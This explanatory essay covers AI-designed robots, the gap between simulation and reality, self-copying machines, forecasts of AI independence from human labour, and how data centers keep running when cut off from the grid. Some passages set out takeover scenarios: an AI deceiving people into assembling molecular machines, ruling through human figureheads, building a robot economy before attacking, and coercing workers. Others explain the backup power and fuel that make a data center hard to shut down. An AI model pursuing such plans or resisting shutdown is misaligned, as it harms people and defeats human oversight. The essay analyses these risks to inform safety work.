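Evolution is slow because most random changes make a design worse. Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient automatic design of robots*, replaced the random changes with calculated ones. If x is the list of numbers that describes a design and F(x) is the robot's speed in simulation, the basic idea is:

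new x = x + η∇F(x)

The gradient, ∇F(x), shows how a small increase in each number would affect the robot's speed, and η sets the step size. The program therefore adjusts every part of the design at once, in the direction that should make the robot faster.

The design began as a slab 20 centimeters long and 14 high, with 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle in random places. Each hole had two coordinates and a radius, and each muscle patch had two coordinates, which made 320 numbers to adjust. Moving and merging the holes could cut the slab into limbs. The holes had soft edges in the simulation because the method needs small changes in a design to have gradual effects.

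After ten simulations, which took less than 30 seconds on a laptop, the slab had legs and moved half its body length per second. Matthews and colleagues repeated the process from 99 other random starts, and the average speed across all 100 was 0.45 body lengths per second. The average was 0.31 when the program could change only the shape, and 0.08 when it could change only the muscles. It helps to design the two together, because a shape that works well with one arrangement of muscles may work badly with another.

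The researchers cast the two halves of the physical robot in silicone by hand, glued them together, and connected the hollow "muscles" to an outside air supply that inflated them twice a second. The robot had no motor, battery, sensor or computer. They dusted it and the ground with cornstarch to match the friction in the simulator, and put rails on either side to keep it moving straight. In these conditions, it moved significantly farther than a robot with an unoptimized body.

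This is good evidence that a computer can design a simple body very quickly, but weaker evidence about complicated machines. Matthews and colleagues note that the method may not extend easily to metal parts and rotating motors, and that they optimized the body only for speed, not for reliability, safety or energy use.

### Language models as robot designers

In these projects, people decided beforehand what kinds of parts and changes the program could try. A language model can instead work from a written description and write both the design file and the controller. In *ArtifactArena*, Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to design fighting robots for a simulated platform 15 meters across. A robot won mainly by pushing its opponent off the platform or pinning it down.

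To qualify, a robot had to avoid losing a best-of-three match against a 342-kilogram plastic block that did nothing. Each model made 250 attempts without seeing any results. Of the 5,250 attempts, 2,242 qualified, or 43 percent. The models' rates ranged from 2 percent for Grok 4.5 to 91 percent for Claude Fable 5. In one set of robots, 96 controllers could detect that the robot was upside down and reverse its wheels, although the models had never seen a robot flip over.

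The models did much better with feedback. When they received match results and could revise their designs up to ten times, 19 of the 21 produced a qualifying robot in every run. But Tiwary and colleagues stress that a robot that succeeds in their simulator may not work in reality. The simulator treats a motor as a force with a weight attached, so a design doesn't depend on finding a motor for sale that fits.

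*Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) asked language models for a robot design that people could build. The models received a picture of a small gorilla robot, the specifications of real motors, and examples of how to mount them. Software then ran 23 checks on each design, such as whether a screwdriver could reach each screw and whether the limbs would collide. GPT-6 Astra's design passed 15. The designs from three older OpenAI models passed between four and six, with mistakes such as a forearm that ran through a leg. Each model made only one design, so the exact scores could easily change in a second attempt.

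People corrected the remaining faults in GPT-6 Astra's design, printed the parts and assembled the robot with eight motors they had bought. The robot ran from a separate computer and an external power supply.

GPT-6 Astra also did much of the work on the controllers. It wrote a sequence of target positions for the limbs, chose how to score attempts at following them, and ran a training program that learned by trial and error in simulation. After looking at the result, it revised the targets, the scoring or both. In one task, a simulated robot had to walk with high steps. The first version lifted two feet at a time, and the robot's rear legs gave way. GPT-6 Astra changed the walk so that the robot lifted one foot at a time and shifted its weight over the others. Controllers for walking and waving also worked on the physical gorilla without further training.

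### From simulation to a real obstacle course

The simulation-to-reality gap affects robot bodies as well as movements, and an automatic search for good designs can make it worse. Suppose a design x scores S(x) in simulation:

S(x) = R(x) + e(x)

R(x) is the real performance of design x, and e(x) is the simulator's error. A program that keeps the designs with the highest S will find some that work in reality, but it will also favor those that the simulator overrates. The more designs it tries, the more chances it has to find one that the simulator greatly overrates.

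The robots from 2000 fit this pattern. The one that was slowest in simulation moved 38.5 centimeters there and 38.4 in reality, after a correction for its smaller printed size. The other two moved 59.6 and 85.1 centimeters in simulation but only 22.5 and 23.4 in reality. Lipson and Pollack explain that the limbs slipped more on the real surface than in simulation. The robot that moved farthest in simulation had the biggest shortfall, though three robots are too few to establish a trend.

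In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured the gap with many more machines. They gave AI agents a stock of about 3,000 plastic building-brick parts, along with motors and a battery box. The agents had to design robots and write a timed program for the motors. The robots had to cross ten obstacles, including a wall, a narrow bridge and a rope, each at three levels of difficulty. They had no sensors, so the program ran the same way whatever happened.

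The first simulator used published information about the parts. The researchers built 15 robots that had crossed obstacles in this simulator, and none crossed the real obstacles in 44 tries. Tires slipped, long frames sagged, and gears moved apart until their teeth no longer met. One type of pin held less than a fifth of the twisting force that it could hold in the simulator.

Claude Opus 5.5 then improved the simulator. People took measurements it requested, such as the angle at which a part slid down a tilted board. It also compared videos of the failed runs with their simulations and changed the simulated physics to match the videos. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol then designed new robots with the improved simulator. Each of the four models tried ten obstacles per level, for a total of 40 tasks per level. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Nehme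 and colleagues report.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Crossed in simulation | Also crossed in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 40 | 39 | 30 |
| Level 2 | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| Level 3 | 40 | 19 | 8 |

Overall, 66 percent of the robots that succeeded in simulation also succeeded in reality, up from none out of 15, although each robot had up to three tries and needed only one success.

The agents then received videos of the 18 real failures at levels 1 and 2. In one, a robot designed by Opus 5.5 had spun its spoked wheels against a ridge. Opus 5.5 lowered the friction of plastic in its simulator from 0.39 to 0.30, after which the simulated robot got stuck too. Its next robot had slower, stronger gears and wheels shaped like legs, and crossed the ridge. After one round of redesigns, only five of the 18 failures remained, so 93 percent of the robots at these levels had a version that worked. The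 agents had seen their earlier robots fail on the same obstacles, so this result measures how well they fix a known failure, not how often they would succeed the first time on a new course.

The results also suggest that the language models contributed prior knowledge of mechanisms such as cable cars, walking machines and levers. Random search and an evolutionary algorithm passed none of the tasks with the same number of simulations, because they mostly produced vehicles with wheels or tracks. The language models still needed the simulator, since the best one passed only two of 30 tasks with one attempt and no feedback.

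General-purpose robots were much harder to design. When each model had to design one robot for all ten of the easiest obstacles, the four robots crossed between 20 and 60 percent of them in reality. Different obstacles favor different designs, such as a narrow robot for a narrow bridge or a light, hanging robot for a rope.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Language and Physics*, used simulator results and human feedback to improve a language model's designs for robots that bend along their length, like an elephant's trunk. According to Nehme and colleagues, Chen's team built three of these robots and also found differences between simulation and reality. Better simulators will help, but so far people have found the errors by building robots and watching them fail. An AI without people or robots to run those tests would have to rely on its simulator.

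### Making the parts

A 3D printer suits an AI designer because it turns a file into an object without special molds or tools. It builds the object in thin layers, usually of plastic. The gorilla's layers were 0.2 millimeters thick, which is fine enough for limbs and brackets.

3D printing is not nearly fine enough to make chips. The smallest features of an advanced chip are roughly 20 nanometers across, about 10,000 times smaller than the gorilla's printed layers, and making a chip takes extremely pure materials and hundreds of steps. A typical electric motor combines copper wire, magnets, a steel shaft and bearings that must fit together precisely. A lithium battery contains thin films of reactive chemicals sealed away from moisture. Researchers have printed simple batteries and electromagnetic coils, but the robot builders described here bought their motors and electronics. Matthews's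 silicone robot needed no motor because a purchased air valve outside the robot did the same job.

An AI could order such parts without owning a factory. Online manufacturers such as Xometry and Protolabs accept a design file, quote a price automatically, make the part in metal or plastic and ship it. Other companies make circuit boards and solder the components on. An agent with a bank card could place these orders much as Luna hired its painters. It would need money, a delivery address and someone to unpack the parts.

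Buying the motors and chips for ten robots would be a minor expense. Depending on those parts becomes a serious problem for an AI trying to operate entirely without people, because people run the long supply chains that produce them.

### Assembly and repair

At MIT, people built 135 robots designed by AI agents, using about 13,000 pieces. Building, repairing and testing them took an estimated 240 hours. A typical successful robot had 114 pieces and took about 80 minutes to assemble. It had 2.6 times as many pieces as the simplest successful design for the same task, and an analysis found 20 places where an earlier piece blocked a later one. The agents' instructions rewarded crossing an obstacle, not ease of assembly, so the agents might design robots that are easier to build if asked to.

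A robot could in principle do this work. But even at the 89.6 percent success rate that Google DeepMind reported for precise insertion, about 12 of the 114 pieces would need a second try, and a failed first try might knock other pieces loose. Factories avoid much of this difficulty by designing the product, the tools and the robots' movements together, which is practical for thousands of identical machines but much less so for a single new design.

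Another approach is to build robots from identical modules that attach to each other. *Robot Metabolism* (2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2025, describes robots made of Truss Links, motorized bars with magnetic connectors at their ends. A robot made of these links can add a loose one to its body. In the experiments, one robot shed a dead link and replaced it with one it found. A robot also helped a flat arrangement of links fold into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base.

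A person controlled all the physical experiments from a keyboard, by sending commands to chosen links or starting prepared sequences. The experiments therefore showed that the bodies could grow and repair themselves, but did not show that software could decide when and how to do it. The robots also needed a supply of finished links, each with its own motors, battery and electronics. Using modules makes assembly easier, but the modules still contain the parts that are difficult to make.

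### Machines that copy themselves

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to make a copy of itself. His design had a constructor that could build any machine from a written description, a copier that could duplicate the description, and a controller that ran both. The machine also carried a description of these three parts. The controller would have the constructor build a new set of the parts, then have the copier duplicate the description, and put the duplicate into the new machine.

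The machine uses the description twice, as instructions to follow and as text to copy. Self-reproduction had looked impossible because the description would have to include a full description of itself, and so would never end. Copying the description avoids this problem, because a copier can duplicate a text without a further description of it. Cells similarly use DNA as instructions for making proteins and copy it for their offspring.

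Von Neumann imagined his machine in a store of ready-made parts. He acknowledged that by not explaining how to make the parts, he had left out half of the problem, perhaps the more important half. Robot builders still depend on ready-made parts. RepRap, a British project that began in 2005, designed a 3D printer that could print many of its own plastic parts. By 2008, one had printed the plastic parts for another, but people bought the motors, metal rods and electronics and assembled the machine. Lipson and Pollack called their system "a primitive replicating robot", but their crawling robots could not have made a motor or a printer, or even loaded a printer with plastic.

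If self-copying robots had to buy even one part, the supply of that part would limit how fast they could multiply, and cutting it off would stop their growth. If robots could make everything they needed and each copied itself once a month, one robot would become 4,096 in a year. If each copy needed a purchased set of motors and suppliers delivered 100 sets a month, the robots could build at most 1,200 copies in that year, however fast they worked.

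### The molecular route

Living cells avoid this problem because they make all their own working parts, including tiny rotating motors, from simple chemicals. Some writers therefore expect an advanced AI to build with molecules instead of metal and plastic.

Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", describes a scenario in which a superintelligent AI builds its own machines. The AI works out which molecules would assemble into a primitive machine, orders them from commercial laboratories, and uses payment or deception to get someone to mix them. The resulting machine follows instructions to build a better machine, which then builds a still better one. The AI needs people only at the start, because it soon has its own tools.

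The scenario assumes that the AI could predict how a protein folds into its working shape, which seemed less plausible in 2008 than it does now because the problem had been unsolved for decades. Since 2020, AI programs have predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately, and researchers use related programs to design new proteins. But the shape of one protein is a small part of the scenario. Many new molecules would have to work together as a machine that follows instructions, and nobody has shown that a designer could get this right without repeated experiments. Even simple plastic robots failed in ways that their designers' simulator did not predict.

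The later steps rely on ideas from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992) that molecular machines could build products with atomic precision. His main evidence came from biology, where the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins amino acids in the order specified by another molecule. Drexler reasoned that if evolution could produce such a machine, engineers could too, and that they could eventually use stronger materials than protein. Machines that held reactive molecules in exactly the right positions could make many things, including more machines.

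Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought this was impossible. In 2001, he raised two objections that became known as "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". A chemical reaction involves many neighboring atoms, so a machine controlling all of them would need more tiny arms than there is room for. The arms would also be made of atoms, so the atoms they carried might stick to them instead of going where they should.

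Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that grip single atoms. Enzymes and ribosomes bring whole molecules together in the right positions without such fingers. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley accepted that enzymes work but pointed out that they generally need water, which rules out many materials, such as metals and crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that machines like ribosomes could be the first step toward machines that work without water. Smalley replied that bringing molecules together mechanically is not enough to make them react as intended.

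Ribosomes are a counterexample to the objection about fingers, at least for proteins, but they don't show that a machine could make Drexler's stronger materials. A 2006 report by the US National Research Council found that nobody could reliably predict such systems' speed, error rate or range of products, and called for experiments. In 2013, chemists at the University of Manchester demonstrated an artificial molecule that joined three amino acids in a set order, but it could not copy itself or be reprogrammed. The first step of Yudkowsky's scenario uses biological molecules, so it could work even if Smalley was right about metals and silicon. In that case, the later and more powerful machines might not work.

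In 2020, a team including Sam Kriegman and Josh Bongard, who later worked with Matthews on the silicone robot, announced living robots built from frog cells. An evolutionary program arranged simulated blocks of skin and heart muscle into bodies that moved. A biologist then shaped real cells from frog embryos to match, using fine forceps and a heated wire under a microscope. The robots were less than a millimeter wide, and some crept along the bottom of a dish. They lived for a week or more on the energy stored in their cells.

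In 2021, the team reported that clusters of frog cells could push loose cells into piles, and that some piles grew into new clusters that did the same. This replication usually stopped after one or two generations, but a C-shaped body designed by the evolutionary program extended it to as many as four. The researchers had to supply fresh loose cells for each generation, much as von Neumann's machine needed its store of parts. The program chose only the shape of the body, and the cells' ability to move and stick together came from the frog.

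## Could AI systems keep their hardware running without people?

Like the frog-cell robots, which needed people for fresh cells, AI systems depend on people for almost everything physical, including chips, electricity, and building repairs. If people all stopped doing this work, the AI systems would eventually stop too. This gives people a check on AI that works even if nobody understands a model's goals, but the check weakens as machines take over the work.

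The check would disappear if AI became what Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient. Cotra, whose figures Karnofsky used to estimate the number of AI copies, works at METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they need, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to expand its hardware as well as maintain it.

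### How long the machines would last

Suppose everyone stopped work tonight. Nobody has tested this, so the times below are rough estimates based on how the equipment normally behaves.

The chips would last for years. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed nearly 60 percent of them to the chips. At that rate, about one chip in ten would have a fault each year. If every fault were permanent and nobody replaced the chips, half would still work after six or seven years. Many faults clear after a restart, so the chips may last longer. But a failed cooling pump or network switch can disable many chips at once, and an unstaffed data center could lose whole sections within months.

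Electricity would probably fail much sooner. A gas-fired plant burns fuel as the pipeline delivers it and usually stores little. A coal plant may store enough for a month or two, but people run the machines that move the coal and remove the ash. A nuclear reactor holds enough fuel for 18 to 24 months, but it shuts itself down after certain faults and needs operators to restart it. As plants shut down, the remaining ones would be unable to meet demand, so widespread blackouts seem likely within days or weeks. Backup generators would add a little time. Some hydroelectric dams could run unattended for longer. Solar panels last 25 to 30 years, so a data center with its own panels and batteries might outlive the grid by years, until the electronics connecting them wore out.

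Without people, a chip factory would stop within days, because its machines need constant adjustment, cleaning and deliveries of gases and chemicals. Restarting one is slow even with a full staff. After a winter storm cut the power to Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, the company needed more than a month to restore normal production. An AI could keep running on its existing chips at first, but it could no longer add more or replace those that broke.

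Without people, mines and transport would stop almost at once, though existing stocks would delay shortages for a while. Makers of silicon wafers melt silicon in containers made of very pure quartz, much of which comes from mines around one town in North Carolina. A hurricane closed those mines in September 2024, but they reopened within weeks, before a serious shortage developed. Some Australian iron mines use driverless trucks, but these still need mechanics.

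An AI could keep running for a time on what people had left behind. With solar panels, a warehouse of spare chips and some capable robots, it might have years to rebuild the rest of what it needed. Robots could salvage parts from cars and factories to build more robots. But a robot built from salvage would probably be less precise and wear out sooner than the one that built it, so the process might stall long before it produced a working chip factory.

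Cotra points out in a later post on Planned Obsolescence that removing people from any major sector of the economy has always cut its output to zero. Tractors and combine harvesters greatly increase a farm's yield, but they stand still without people. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can produce anything at all by themselves. At "parity", removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", removing the people would increase output, as it already does in chess. An AI industry that had only just reached adequacy could survive without people, but it would lose most of its output.

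### Ten years or fifty?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in *Asterisk* magazine, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave very different forecasts for self-sufficient AI. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within 10 years, and she has written that it might arrive within five. Lee, who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

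Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first humanoid robot that can do everything a person can and the production of 100 million to a billion affordable ones. He bases this partly on a visit six years earlier to a university where small delivery robots from Starship brought people lunch. They worked well, and he wrote then that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects a combination of maintenance, engineering work and thin profits.

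Cotra thinks software is the main thing holding humanoid robots back, while Lee, like Rodney Brooks, doubts that their hands are good enough. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* supports Lee with measurements. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, but the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 could carry 9, and the Shadow hand, which its maker advertised as the most advanced in the world, could carry 4. Better hands need new materials and sensors, and testing them in simulation is a poor substitute for a month of hard use.

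A reader of that article replied that people learn to steer an unfamiliar robot by remote control in hours, so a very intelligent AI should be able to do at least as well with the same hardware. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, adds that amputees have farmed and welded using a prosthesis made of two hooks with no sense of touch. These examples support Cotra's view for many ordinary tasks. Lee himself says that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most work if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

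Lee's stronger objection is that a human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut, while a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is useless to most businesses, however skillful it is. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that a factory running 99 percent of the time loses about five hours a month, and that a stopped production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. Many customers therefore ask for 99.99 percent, which would reduce the loss to about three minutes a month. Agility, an American robot manufacturer, claims to have reached 99.99 percent in some specific jobs, but not with a robot that does many different ones.

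Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that so much depends on things only particular workers know, such as which setting stops a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on that knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that smarter systems will learn what is missing by trial and error.

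Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, suggested that chip factories have a much stronger reason to automate than a lunch delivery service does. Lee wasn't sure, because if the routine work is already automated and factories are short of engineers who can diagnose a strange fault at night, replacing the other workers saves wages without producing many more chips. But Cotra expects demand for AI chips to exceed supply, so anything that helps companies build and staff new factories would be valuable. Both could be right about the present, but they disagree about whether AI can learn the engineer's job within ten years.

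Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees, though neither has counted. Lee thinks a weaker milestone, in which unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI tells them, could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. Cotra finds it plausible that such a system would need only thousands of people alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would need far more because the jobs are scattered. For example, someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile, and someone else has to crawl under a building to connect a cable. Even if robots did 99 percent of each job, he thinks a person would have to be nearby for the rest.

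The cost of repairs matters more the more people an AI has to replace. Lee says that an AI that needed only a thousand humanoid bodies could tolerate robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them, but that this would be hopeless if it needed tens of millions.

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next few years: how many humanoid robots companies make, how good the robots' hands are, and how much they cost to buy and repair. Lee pays particular attention to humanoids because people usually still have to carry parts between specialized machines. Cotra would also count progress in specialized machines, and wants somebody to map the whole chain from mines to data centers and record how many people each step needs. Researchers could then track that number each year instead of relying on Cotra's and Lee's guesses.

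### From 10,000 robots to 100 million

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts from an output of perhaps 10,000 humanoids a year at about $100,000 each. Steady doubling would turn this into a very large number surprisingly soon. If output doubles every D years, the time to grow from Q₀ to Q is:

t = D × log₂(Q/Q₀)

Increasing output from 10,000 robots a year to 100 million takes 13.3 doublings, which is a little over 13 years if output doubles yearly and 6.6 years if it doubles every six months. Todd thinks it reasonable to expect costs to fall by 20 percent with each doubling. At that rate, the $100,000 robot would eventually cost about $5,000.

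In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research organization Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. If this continued, output would reach about 75 million in 2031. But they call the trend anomalous, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. They put more trust in the figures for four-legged robots, which have paying customers in inspection and security. Production of four-legged robots doubles every 10 months. At that rate, humanoid output would take 11 years to reach 100 million.

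A shortage of parts could end this growth first. A motor spins fast but with little force, so most joints need a reducer, a set of precise gears that trades speed for force. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid has six reducers of one kind, of which the world makes about 3 million a year, and four of another, of which it makes about 2 million. Each supply is enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other machine gets any. If humanoid production doubled every six months, it would reach that limit in two and a half years. Suppliers can expand, because reducers are much easier to make than chips, but robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many.

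Building a new factory also takes at least six to nine months in China and usually more than two years in Western countries. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Demand might also run out if the robots proved unreliable. In the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter plane production rose from 25 percent to 180 percent, but production collapsed when the government stopped buying.

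Denain and Rivière estimate how many humanoid robots could be made each year if the robots became very useful at the end of 2027 and money was no obstacle. They think an output of 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable three years later, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck. They assume that ordinary engineers and workers run the expansion, so robots that helped to build factories could speed it up.

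Other estimates are much higher. According to *Once robots can do physical jobs*, converted car factories might reach an output of a billion robots a year in under five years. A commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up* guesses that reaching that output would take only about a year after superintelligent AI arrives. A billion 70-kilogram robots would weigh only about half as much as the cars the world makes each year, but if they used the same gears as Denain and Rivière's humanoid, they would need 2,000 times the current output of one type of reducer.

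### The industrial explosion

Robots could increase their numbers by building more robots. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect this to happen in three stages. First, AI directs human workers through cameras and earpieces, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Then robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Finally, very small machines take over production, and the number of machines might double in days or weeks.

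The first stage would make people more productive but leave AI as dependent on them as before. That dependence starts to disappear in the second stage, so the speed of that stage matters most here. Davidson and Hadshar estimate it in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturing, which each year produces about half as much value as its buildings and machines are worth. If all of that value were new machinery, the stock would double in about two years, and they think better management by AI would cut this to a year or less. The second method assumes that a robot costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly adds expense, which raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labor lowers it to about one. They present these estimates as rough, and their appendix ends with the vaguer answer of "a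 few years".

These figures assume that the machines put everything they make into further growth. In a discussion of *The industrial explosion*, a reply on the research note's behalf conceded that people today consume 80 percent of output and reinvest 20, which would make each doubling take five times as long. The first method also doesn't subtract machines that wear out. Both effects fit into one formula for the doubling time:

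T = ln 2/(sb − d)

Here b is the yearly rate at which the machines could add to their stock if they reinvested everything, s is the share they actually reinvest, and d is the share that wears out each year. If the stock would double in one year with full reinvestment and no wear, b is 0.69. If s falls to 0.2, doubling takes five years. If machines also last ten years on average, it takes 18 years, and if they last less than about seven years, the stock shrinks. Lee's worry about repairs therefore applies to growth too, although with full reinvestment the stock would keep growing as long as machines lasted more than about 17 months.

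Binder expects reinvestment to rise, because the main reason more factories aren't built today is a lack of workers to staff them. He used 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it made all its own inputs, including robot workers. He found that output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Growth would start more slowly, since hardly any automated factories exist yet, and electricity generation would take about four years to double.

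Energy is one of the critics' main concerns. One commenter on the Forethought note cited a review which found that solar panels take one to four years to generate the energy used to make them, so a solar-powered factory could not copy itself faster than that. Others replied that this limits current panels rather than solar power in general, since duckweed, a small water plant, runs on sunlight and doubles in days. Other critics think the growth Davidson and Hadshar predict is too slow, because a superintelligent AI would learn more from each robot it built.

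All these calculations assume that AI can already do the physical work, which Lee disputes. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that almost nobody estimates how long a capable AI would need to develop a given physical technology. Binder's result is good evidence that an automated economy could grow quickly, but it doesn't show when one will exist.

An economy can also grow without becoming independent of people. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is a good answer to the claim that a few difficult jobs would prevent rapid growth. But the economy would still need people for the remaining task, so production would stop if they refused to work.

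### Does dependence prevent an attack?

An AI that killed the people who run the power plants would soon lose its electricity, so it would have a reason not to attack humanity while it still needed people. *One does not simply replace the humans* argues that even an AI that secretly wanted to be rid of people would have to cooperate with them for a long time, while it acquired everything from silicon mines to final assembly.

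Alexey Turchin, a writer on catastrophic risks, accepts much of this in his essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. He describes an AI with no superhuman intelligence or molecular machines. It gains power in one country behind human figureheads, builds a robot economy there, and only then attacks everyone else. He thinks building the robot economy would be the most dangerous step for the AI, because other countries could see the construction and bomb it.

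Turchin partly admits that the plan has a weakness. He says that building the robot economy might take about a year, and that it would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy. That is faster than Binder expects even for an open effort with the whole economy behind it, and it would be very hard to hide. Some readers replied that the AI would not need to hide anything, because companies would gladly buy data centers that robots can maintain and would help with any work the robots couldn't do. Cotra likewise expects AI companies and chipmakers to compete to automate their own work. If so, people would remove the check themselves for commercial reasons, without any AI having to plan it.

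Even before that happens, dependence on people deters only an AI that cares about continuing to exist. Turchin notes that an AI could kill everybody, and itself, without any robots. If someone told a system to minimize the warming that people will cause in the future, and it took this literally, killing everyone would achieve the goal, even if the system itself shut down a week later. Dependence would also fail to deter an AI that wrongly believed its robots could run a chip factory. AI-designed robots have already failed in reality after succeeding in simulation.

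The argument also applies only to killing nearly everyone. An AI could cut off a city's water or cause a blackout in another country and still have all the workers it needed. It could even take power while depending on people, as human rulers do. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly control the world while people still did essential physical work for them. Farmers and electricians could then stop the AI systems by refusing to work, but they would have to act together, and the systems could threaten or reward them individually.

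The protection also depends on how many people an AI needs. If it needs 10 million, about one person in 800 worldwide must cooperate, including many with rare skills. If it needs 1,000, one in 8 million is enough, and it could plausibly find that many who were willing, paid or frightened. This is why Cotra wants to track the number as it falls from millions to thousands. Lee's point about the mine in Chile still applies to a small group, because a thousand helpers in one place can't repair a cable on another continent. An AI could reduce that problem by putting its power supply, spare parts and chips on one site with its helpers.

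## What happens when a data center is switched off?

If an AI put its chips, power supply and helpers on one site, people would also have only one place to shut down. Large AI models already run mostly in big data centers, some of which use as much electricity as a city. How hard it is to switch one off depends largely on its backup power.

### From the power line to the chips

A large data center takes its electricity from a high-voltage line, and transformers lower the voltage. When the grid fails, the equipment between the transformers and the chips responds in a fixed way:

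1. Switchgear. These cabinets of circuit breakers connect the building to the grid or to its own generators. When the grid voltage disappears, the controls open the breaker to the grid and signal the generators to start.
2. Batteries. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) switches the computers to batteries in a fraction of a sixtieth of a second. The batteries usually last a few minutes.
3. Generators. Diesel engines typically take over within half a minute and run until they break down or use up their fuel.
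4. Racks. These cabinets hold the computers. Each computer's power supply stores enough charge for a hundredth of a second or so, which covers the moment when the UPS switches over.

The change is hard to notice from inside the building. Shalin Savalia, who designs such systems at Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that there is often no bang or smoke and that the computers don't lose a single transaction.

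A large data center spreads its backup power across many units, so there is no single battery to disconnect. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, from the organization that sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes central uninterruptible power supply (UPS) units of 2 to 5 megawatts and small ones of 3 to 4 kilowatts inside the racks. A 100-megawatt site would need at least 20 of the large units or 25,000 of the small ones. Instead of batteries, some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel, which generates electricity for long enough to start a diesel engine.

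The cooling pumps need backup power too. A rack of AI chips can draw about 120 kilowatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. If its cooling loop holds 50 kilograms of water and nothing removes the heat, the water warms by more than half a degree Celsius per second. The chips would soon slow down or shut off automatically. Stopping the coolant can therefore also stop a model, though it may damage the hardware.

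The time a site can run without the grid depends mostly on its fuel tanks. Suppose a site uses 100 megawatts, including cooling, and stores enough diesel for 48 hours:

energy = 100 MW × 48 h = 4,800 MWh

diesel = 4,800,000 kWh × 0.27 liters per kWh ≈ 1.3 million liters

A liter of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of heat, so this consumption figure means that the generators turn about 37 percent of that heat into electricity, which is realistic for large generators. The site burns 27,000 liters an hour, a little less than a large tanker truck carries, so one delivery an hour could keep it running. If the operator cut the site's power use to 25 megawatts by switching off most of its chips, the same tanks would last eight days.

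Some AI data centers have much less backup. In November 2025, Microsoft said it could do without generators and UPS units for the AI chips at its Fairwater site in Atlanta because the local grid was so reliable. Chips without backup would stop as soon as the grid connection failed.

### Off the grid and still computing

Data centers in Northern Virginia have repeatedly disconnected from the grid without anyone requesting it. On the evening of July 10, 2024, a protective device failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic controls repeatedly switched the line back on to test whether the fault had cleared, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power.

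The utility had not disconnected any of them. NERC traced most of the loss to data center controls that count voltage dips. After three dips, typically within a minute, these controls switch the site to backup power until a person reconnects it to the grid. About 1,260 megawatts left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours. During that time, the sites' own backup systems powered the computers.

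On July 22, 2026, the failure of a single power line caused data centers to disconnect from the grid operated by PJM, which covers much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, almost 4 percent of the total. The first data centers to disconnect made the grid's voltage rise, which caused others to disconnect as well.

Disconnecting many data centers at once can endanger the grid because power plants suddenly produce more than customers use, which raises the frequency and voltage. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, but a much larger drop in demand could damage equipment or cause a wider blackout. In an emergency, grid operators would have good reason to disconnect data centers in stages.

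### Who can disconnect a data center?

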